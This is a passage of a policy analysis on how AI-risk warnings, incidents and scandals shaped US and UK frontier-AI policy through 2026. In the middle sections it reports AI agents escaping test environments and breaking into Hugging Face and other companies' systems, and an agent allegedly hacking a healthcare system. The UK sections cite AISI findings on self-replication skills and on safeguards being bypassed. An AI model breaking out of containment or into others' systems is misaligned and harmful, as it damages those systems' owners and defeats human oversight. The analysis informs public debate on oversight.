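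Finally, a warning's effect has to last after the news coverage fades. Governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol for years after the first headlines about the ozone hole. Officials accepted the lessons of Exercise Cygnus but hadn't finished acting on most of them nearly four years later. Ford's vaccination programme lasted less than a year, so Sencer's warning changed a major decision without producing a lasting policy. But stopping the programme was the right response to the evidence by then, so a short-lived policy isn't necessarily a failure of government.

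## Have warnings changed what the US government does?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No company paused, and no government tried to force a pause.

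In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

By the end of 2023, a Senate subcommittee had questioned Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had held closed forums with company heads and researchers. In October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Probably no model had been trained with that much computation yet, so the order was a modest example of pre-emptive policy.

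### Did the letters lead to the executive order?

The letters came before the order, but so did ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers at Stanford University counted 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. ChatGPT, which millions of people were using, could have caused that rise without any open letters. Some of the order also continued older work. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which covered issues including discrimination and privacy, eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

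In 2015 Musk, Stephen Hawking and thousands of others signed an open letter about the benefits and dangers of AI, but it drew nothing like the federal response of 2023. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2015 letter was much milder, but it suggests that signatures from famous people have little effect until officials can try the technology.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and heard how AI could clone a voice. Reed added that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain had given Biden more to worry about. Reed didn't credit the letters, though an anecdote told to the press doesn't rule out other influences.

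The warnings probably affected what the order contained more than when it came. ChatGPT's popularity explains why a president would want an AI policy, but not why the policy singled out models larger than any in use or called for better screening of synthetic DNA. Those ideas came from specialists worried about future capabilities, and some people in the White House, such as Ben Buchanan, shared that worry. The specialists might have been just as influential if nobody had written an open letter.

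### What lasted after 2023

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so its reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months. The testing institute that the Biden administration had set up survived under new names, but it had no power to block a model.

Congress had passed nothing that could replace the order. Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended in a 2024 report that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, told reporters in November 2026 that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything".

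The White House did not welcome warnings about AI in 2025. In October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit his company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, and that they disagreed with Sacks about where the technology was heading. In Albergotti's account, Sacks saw gradual improvement and a competitive market, while Clark feared AI might learn to improve itself. If that is right, at least one senior official expected slower progress than the people warning him.

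Congress spent parts of 2025 debating whether to stop states from regulating AI, as Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress did pass one law on a harm that AI had made worse. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-made fakes, within 48 hours if the person shown didn't consent to their publication. Teenage victims had campaigned for it, and only two members of the House voted against it. The victims could describe what had happened to them, and the remedy was specific. Warnings about future models concern harms that haven't happened yet, so no victims can testify about them.

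### Warnings and breaches in 2026

On 13 May 2026, 35 members of Congress wrote a joint letter in response to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose time horizon METR could no longer measure reliably. They were reacting to an existing model rather than a forecast, and it hadn't yet caused a disaster. But in June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft.

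In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their systems had broken into other companies' computers, according to Senator Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

Some employees of AI companies called for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 September Jacob Coxon went further and announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, Solender reports, so members of Congress couldn't treat him as a lone dissenter.

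Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and cyberattacks on infrastructure, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). But the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign, and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, was planning a vote on data centres instead of frontier models. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China".

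### Bills that were older than the alarm

Many of the proposals that members promoted that week already existed, so Coxon can't have caused them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were already sponsoring a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill, as Solender reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). They had been working together on AI since 2023, when they proposed licences for advanced systems.

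The boldest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), was also planned before Coxon spoke out. Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced it on 3 September, five days before he did, and introduced it on 23 September, two weeks after he resigned.

Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one. A company that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty", and the people responsible could face up to 20 years in prison.

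The ban would also cover what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would let regulators act before superintelligence appears, but it could be very broad, since a regulator might decide that existing models can already deceive people. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have exceeded people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators enforcing the ban on superintelligence itself would have to decide how many abilities a system needs before it breaks the law.

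Sanders and Casar cited the breaches by AI agents as grounds for the bill. They also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. But the breaches may not have changed Sanders's mind about slowing AI, because he had already called for a pause in late 2025, when he talked mostly about jobs. The breaches gave him a new argument, and perhaps a reason to propose a much stricter law.

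### Amodei's essays

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed. But Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money, and asked why Congress should panic when the government could use existing laws.

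Companies that are spending heavily to keep up with each other could save money by agreeing to slow down. But a legislator can't tell from this motive whether the danger is real, and a law that applied to every company would stop any of them from using a slowdown to catch up.

In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei was more specific about the law he wanted. He asked for five things, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

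- companies should assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it
- the government, or auditors it approves, should test models and be able to block dangerous ones
- independent evaluators should have almost the same access as employees
- companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one
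- more capable models should have to meet stricter safety and security standards

He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. He also thought stopping AI development altogether was impractical and undesirable, so he and Sanders were asking Congress for very different laws.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement. If a company built a new model every four months and each model immediately started helping to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

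Anthropic adopted the 14-day version for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* described the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait later. The gap is also a reasonable argument for a law, since a company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors.

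### What the White House has accepted

President Trump consistently rejected binding rules on AI. At the United Nations in September he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". After the midterm elections he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

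The Trump administration did accept some voluntary measures. In early August it introduced an optional security review for companies about to release an advanced model, though eNCA reports that the review's scope was unclear. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

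The August review can't have been a response to Coxon, who hadn't yet resigned. It came soon after the breach of Hugging Face, but that doesn't show that the breach caused it. The accord followed the breaches, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay, so its timing can't show which of them mattered most. The accord may also have suited a president who wanted to respond to public alarm without limiting the companies.

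Casar objected that no other industry regulates itself according to its own tolerance for risk. Voluntary measures can still help if companies keep to them and outsiders can see the results. They are weakest when a company believes its rivals are about to overtake it, which is when the public would most need them.

### The new majority in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on Associated Press race calls. They will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

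That is enough to hold hearings and compel testimony, but not to make a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would then need all their own members, plus up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Before the election, Trump told an interviewer that he would "become Mr. Veto", though he also expected to make some deals.

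It isn't clear that Democrats won because of AI. In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democratic voters and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many of these voters cared about frontier models. The day after the election, Schumer named three priorities for Senate Democrats: the cost of living, corruption and checking Trump. Murray and Miranda don't report him naming AI as a priority in *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*. A day later he added protecting consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

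Many legislators kept talking about AI after the election, which suggests that the election wasn't the only reason for their concern. On 19 November Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates for Senate leader that the chamber was "acting too slowly". He asked for independent evaluations of models and a select committee, and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). By then Schumer's spokeswoman was also calling AI a top priority. But electoral motives remained. Hickenlooper described the next two years as an "audition" before the presidential election.

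Several Democrats have more detailed plans. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* warns that Democrats still disagree about licensing, liability and taxes, and that deadlock could last until the 2028 election.

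Members of Congress also disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer hadn't said whether he wanted one. The Republican Ted Cruz thought a new committee made no sense but hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

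The new majority will also have many other subjects to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised inquiries into Nvidia's chip sales, Google's dealings with schools and the government's use of surveillance technology. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, which could reveal what their companies know about new models. In October, senior House Democrats asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. In January, the Democrats will be able to back such requests with subpoenas.

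On 2 December 2026, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. According to Hindustan Times, he cited disruptions to air travel, banking and email, an outage of a classified communications system, and a statement by the Australian prime minister that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. He presented these as possible early signs of wider breakdowns, but that doesn't show that AI caused all of them. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce his bill in January. He has to reintroduce it because bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends. In early December, federal law still didn't require companies to make frontier models safe.

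### A scandal moves the chip bills

The AI measures closest to passing that month were about chips. In the autumn, media reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy, and members of both parties called for tighter export controls. One of their bills, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have been diverted to a prohibited user. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review changes to the export rules. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach such measures to the annual defence bill.

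Trump would find the defence bill hard to veto because he wants more military spending. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%. He has an interest in sounding hopeful, so the figure may be too high.

Legislators had already been trying to pass such bills, and the scandal improved their chances. This fits Kingdon's account well, because people with a ready-made solution attached it to an event that had nothing to do with the speed of AI progress. Most supporters of the bills want to hold back China rather than slow AI at home. If the bills pass, tracked chips would also make it easier to check compliance with a future agreement to restrain AI, even though Congress has not agreed that AI should be restrained.

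### Why some states passed laws

States were quicker to make binding rules. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could also have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that a smaller model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

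Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. That September he signed SB 53, which was written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report such dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

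California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, before the breach of Hugging Face. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI.

California's experience suggests that a bill's requirements mattered more than forecasts of AI progress. Newsom could sign SB 53 in 2025 without expecting faster progress than he had expected in 2024, because it required much less of companies than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In Casper and colleagues' terms, SB 53 is process regulation, while SB 1047 was closer to substantive regulation.

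State legislators could read the same public forecasts as members of Congress, but they faced fewer obstacles. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both California and New York, and neither state senate needs a 60% vote to pass an ordinary bill. States also don't conduct foreign policy, so a governor is less likely than a president to be accused of losing a race with China. State politicians may also have had different beliefs about the pace of AI, particularly in California, where many of them know people who work for AI companies. But beliefs alone can't explain why Newsom rejected one bill and signed the other a year later.

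Congress's inaction gave states another reason to legislate. Large companies are unlikely to keep a separate safety policy for each state, so a California rule can change what they do everywhere. Federal pre-emption of these laws is now less likely, because most Democratic proposals would set federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. After the midterms Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think states may continue to act faster than Congress.

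### Separating warnings from incidents

The table compares what happened before several American decisions with other things that could explain them.

| Event | What followed | Other likely causes | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letters of 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | ChatGPT, and earlier White House work on AI | Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months |
| Breaches by AI agents in 2026 | The Sanders and Casar bill | Sanders already wanted a pause | He plans to reintroduce it in January 2027 |
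| Coxon's resignation | Calls for a special session and a select committee | The breaches and the coming election | Members were still debating a committee in December |
| Reports about Nvidia's chief executive | A push to put chip controls in the defence bill | Older concerns about China | The outcome was still open in early December |
| The California experts' report | SB 53 | A narrower bill, with some industry support | The law has been in force since January 2026 |

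The last case is the clearest example of expert advice leading to a binding rule. The report came before the law, the legislators cited it in the law's text, and the law is still in force. But the governor had asked the experts to help write a workable policy, so they were much more likely to influence him than people who warn officials uninvited.

Coxon's resignation clearly got Congress's attention. Within days, members named him when they called for action. It is much harder to find a proposal that wouldn't have existed without him. The breaches had a clearer effect, since Sanders and Casar listed them as reasons for their bill. They also weakened a common objection to earlier warnings, that AI escaping its developers' control was only speculation.

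Still, warnings seem to have given American officials many of their ideas about AI, while products, breaches and scandals made those ideas urgent. The break-in at a website might, by itself, have led only to stricter computer security rules. Hickenlooper suggested banning recursive self-improvement, which hadn't happened yet, so the idea must have come from forecasts and warnings. The same is probably true of the 2023 order's threshold for very large models.

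Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted by Claims Journal, thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition to AI regulation. He may be right, but a law passed in response to a crisis would come too late to prevent it.

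## Have warnings changed what the British government does?

AISI has tested frontier models for British ministers since 2023, so they haven't had to rely on companies or campaigners to learn what the models can do. Yet in early December 2026 Britain still had no law written for frontier AI, which suggests that better information isn't enough to produce binding rules.

### From Bletchley to a promised law

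In November 2023, some months after the open letters about AI risk, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak held an international summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. The week before the summit, Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", arguing that it made little sense to write laws for something the government didn't yet understand.

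AISI was supposed to supply that understanding. One aim, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to keep progress from catching Britain and the world "off guard". Eastern Eye recalls that critics thought the institute might slow innovation or duplicate companies' existing work. Sunak planned to gather evidence before making rules. This was a reasonable answer to the evidence dilemma, as long as a later government used the evidence.

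In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour pledged "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, was about to announce an AI bill in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass. He dropped it at the last minute without giving a reason, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. In the speech, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*).

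In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told The Times that the government would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory. He was confident that President Trump wouldn't object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. That June the Guardian reported that he had delayed the bill by at least another year so that it could also cover copyright.

In January 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer complained that ministers had published neither the promised consultation nor a draft bill, 18 months after the election (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)). In June Lord Holmes, a Conservative, was still asking what ministers thought of the case for a bill covering every sector (debate also reproduced by Parallel Parliament). Work on the bill had reportedly lapsed by the time Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, abolished the department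 responsible for it.

### What the testers found meanwhile

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. The best models completed about 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. One model had completed a task that normally requires an expert with up to ten years' experience.

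Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with an AI model and the internet than with the internet alone. In controlled tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI said that models would probably fail to copy themselves in real conditions, and that it had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to.

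One model's safeguards were stronger than those of an earlier generation. AISI's testers needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a general way around them, but they eventually found one for every system they tested.

The department described the report as evidence for decision makers, not policy advice, so ministers could welcome it without having to accept or reject a proposed law.

In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Ministers responded within days with an open letter to businesses, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which explained that AI could now do work that had once required rare criminal expertise. The ministers asked companies to protect themselves but put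 no duty on the developers of such models.

The government's delay looks long compared with the pace of AI progress that AISI has measured. Even at AISI's original estimate of a doubling every eight months, time horizons on cyber tasks would have grown about twelvefold between Labour's manifesto in June 2024 and November 2026.

### Burnham's first months in office

Burnham did not arrive with AI at the top of his list. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, found before he took office that he and his team were not ignoring AI but didn't see it as a priority in itself. The Financial Times later described it as "largely peripheral" for him in July, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

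Burnham himself told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a seat in the cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He thought the minister, Kanishka Narayan, had greatly improved his colleagues' understanding within a few months. Leaders seldom admit that they needed persuading, and this is fairly good evidence that Burnham had underestimated how much attention AI would need, though it doesn't show how fast he had expected AI to progress.

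Parliament began to press Burnham in September, around the time Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of AI threatening human survival within ten years at more than 10%. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

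That month he also said that Britain would put AI at the top of the agenda when it led the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. But on 22 September, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and some mandatory measures before release. In October the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

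Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI law with stronger independent oversight. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

### Guardrails for growth

Two days before that reply, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a detailed account of what existing regulators and laws leave out. The MPs praise AISI's work but point out that it is not a regulator. It relies on voluntary cooperation, so it has no right to see a model before release or to be told about an incident. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nobody has to act on AISI's view.

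The committee found ten gaps. Britain has no agreed definition of which harms and risks are acceptable, and no legal power to demand access to a model. It doesn't require companies to show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, or to report incidents, and it lacks independent checks on their safety claims. Controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally are too weak. The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and there are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models. The committee also wanted clearer liability when AI causes harm, and more protection for whistleblowers.

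It concluded that no single law would fill all these gaps. Targeted legislation could deal with known risks, while a general duty on developers to prevent harm would cover dangers legislators hadn't thought of. The MPs also wanted enforceable digital rights, criminal penalties for using models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. They asked the government for a strategy explaining how its existing and future laws would work together. They said regulation would have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology.

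The committee acknowledges that Britain can do only so much alone, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside its jurisdiction. But Britain can set conditions for companies that want to do business there, and Stuart Harvey, a technology executive quoted by Woollacott, thinks it should consider making transparency one of them. That might work on those companies, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download from abroad, or one that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

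### The attack and the letter

On Friday 27 November someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took services offline as a precaution. The following Monday, Burnham told the chairs of the Commons select committees that regular payments were continuing and that there was no evidence so far that personal data had been stolen (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026).

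He said the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. But ordinary automated tools are also fast, and he didn't describe the rest of the evidence. Investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the numbers could be small. If there had been 12 reports in those six months, 13 in November would make the statement true. Organisations may also have become more likely to suspect AI, or to report it, after months of news about it.

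AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister on Sunday 29 November, and the government published their four-page letter the next day. In the passages Burnham read out, transcribed by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, made three claims with different degrees of confidence:

- AI is advancing rapidly and companies are using it to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development.
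- How far this will go is "highly uncertain", including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement.
- The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

They gave no probability for loss of control in these passages, so a reader can't tell whether they meant 10% or 60%. They were more definite about safety techniques. The Straits Times reports that they wrote that the techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Unlike a forecast, this claim describes what researchers have shown so far, so someone could refute it now by producing the evidence.

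According to Inc. Russia's fuller account of the letter, the directors thought AI could substantially accelerate AI development as early as 2027. They cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents to do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. This is a roughly twelvefold increase in the amount of work, but the figures don't measure how much of it was useful.

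Even partial automation worried them. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders may also learn about this late, because companies now use their best models internally for months before releasing them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, a summary of Politico's reporting, says the directors warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only once it had begun.

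De Zoete and Burnikell also said they might be wrong, because AI could be slowed by shortages of computing power or training data, or by its difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of their figures came from the companies' own assessments. Ministers have less reason to discount a warning from AISI than one from a company, but AISI depended partly on what the companies chose to tell it about this subject.

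Burnham sounded surer than his advisers. In Byrne's transcript, he quotes a passage that calls the prospect of AI improving itself without people highly uncertain, then adds in his own words that it "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes those words to the letter.

### What Burnham announced and what he left out

Burnham said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes G20 leaders will adopt in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. Its four principles are that people should be able to control AI systems at every level, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and that AI should be a force for good and kept from bad actors. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside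 the companies' laboratories.

10 Downing Street also said that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and help other countries and companies test models. Officials would investigate the attack and review every department's cyber defences. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

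The list did not include a bill on frontier AI. When MPs asked about one, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed more laws of its own, according to Business Quarter. The government has set no timetable. The table compares each of the ten gaps the committee identified with the closest item in Downing Street's announcement.

| Gap found by the committee | Nearest measure announced on 30 November |
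|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Proposed standards from AISI, for discussion |
| Legal power to get access to models | An offer of AISI's help with testing |
| Independent checks on safety claims | A principle for the G20 |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | A principle that people can notice problems and step in |
| Evidence of safety before release | None |
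| Mandatory incident reporting | A principle for developers, and a bill that covers cyberattacks on essential services |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | A principle that people can step in |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | An aim of keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only measure in the table that would bind anyone, and Burnham acknowledged that it doesn't fully deal with the challenges of AI. The bill might not cover the department that had just been attacked, because the government was proposing only an amendment committing it to review whether its rules should apply to government services.

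The G20 plan also has a timing problem. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold in the year before the Manchester summit. Burnham accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards before then. But if Britain waits for an international agreement before legislating, the only rules for frontier developers that it has promised for the coming months are AISI's standards, which Inc. Russia describes as voluntary.

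That week the minister Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account in case a cyberattack put their main one out of use, The Week reports.

### Why did Burnham change his position?

Burnham told the committee that his intervention was prompted by AISI and by conversations with company heads and other leaders. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on the Saturday, and said that even people in the laboratories were worried about the lack of guardrails. AISI and the companies were not independent sources, because AISI's letter relied partly on the companies' data.

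The letter probably didn't cause the announcement. It arrived on the Sunday, and by Monday afternoon Burnham had four principles, a cabinet committee and a plan for the G20. He said he had taken "considerable advice" beforehand, so the letter may have been meant to support a statement he was already preparing. AISI's earlier advice could still have persuaded him, although AISI had published striking results in December 2025 and April 2026 without this effect. If its advice was more persuasive in November, one possible reason is the new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, which companies had released only since the summer.

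Tom Ough, a commentator for UnHerd quoted by The Week, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The attack explains the reviews of cyber defences well, since they respond directly to it, but it explains the Manchester Compact much less well. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and a theft or disruption of benefits data has little to do with AI that improves itself. The attack may still have made MPs and journalists more willing to listen.

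Press and parliamentary attention also had some influence. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street felt it had to show it had a grip on the subject. On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had led a Commons debate on AI's risks, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, thinks Burnham's principles echo its report, and they do. But companies and researchers had been proposing transparency and independent testing for years, so the similarity doesn't show that Burnham took these ideas from the committee.

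The G20 presidency best explains why the response took the form of an international compact. A prime minister about to lead the group needs something for it to agree on, and a compact lets him act on AI without first settling his government's disagreements about a domestic law. But the presidency gave him no particular reason to choose AI over trade, debt or climate change, and he probably did so because of the warnings and growing public concern.

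Burnham changed his mind much more about how serious the danger was than about legislation. On 20 November the government was still relying on existing regulators, and ten days later he had no plan for a new law. It was too early to tell whether his concern would outlast the news coverage.

### Three years of testing without a law

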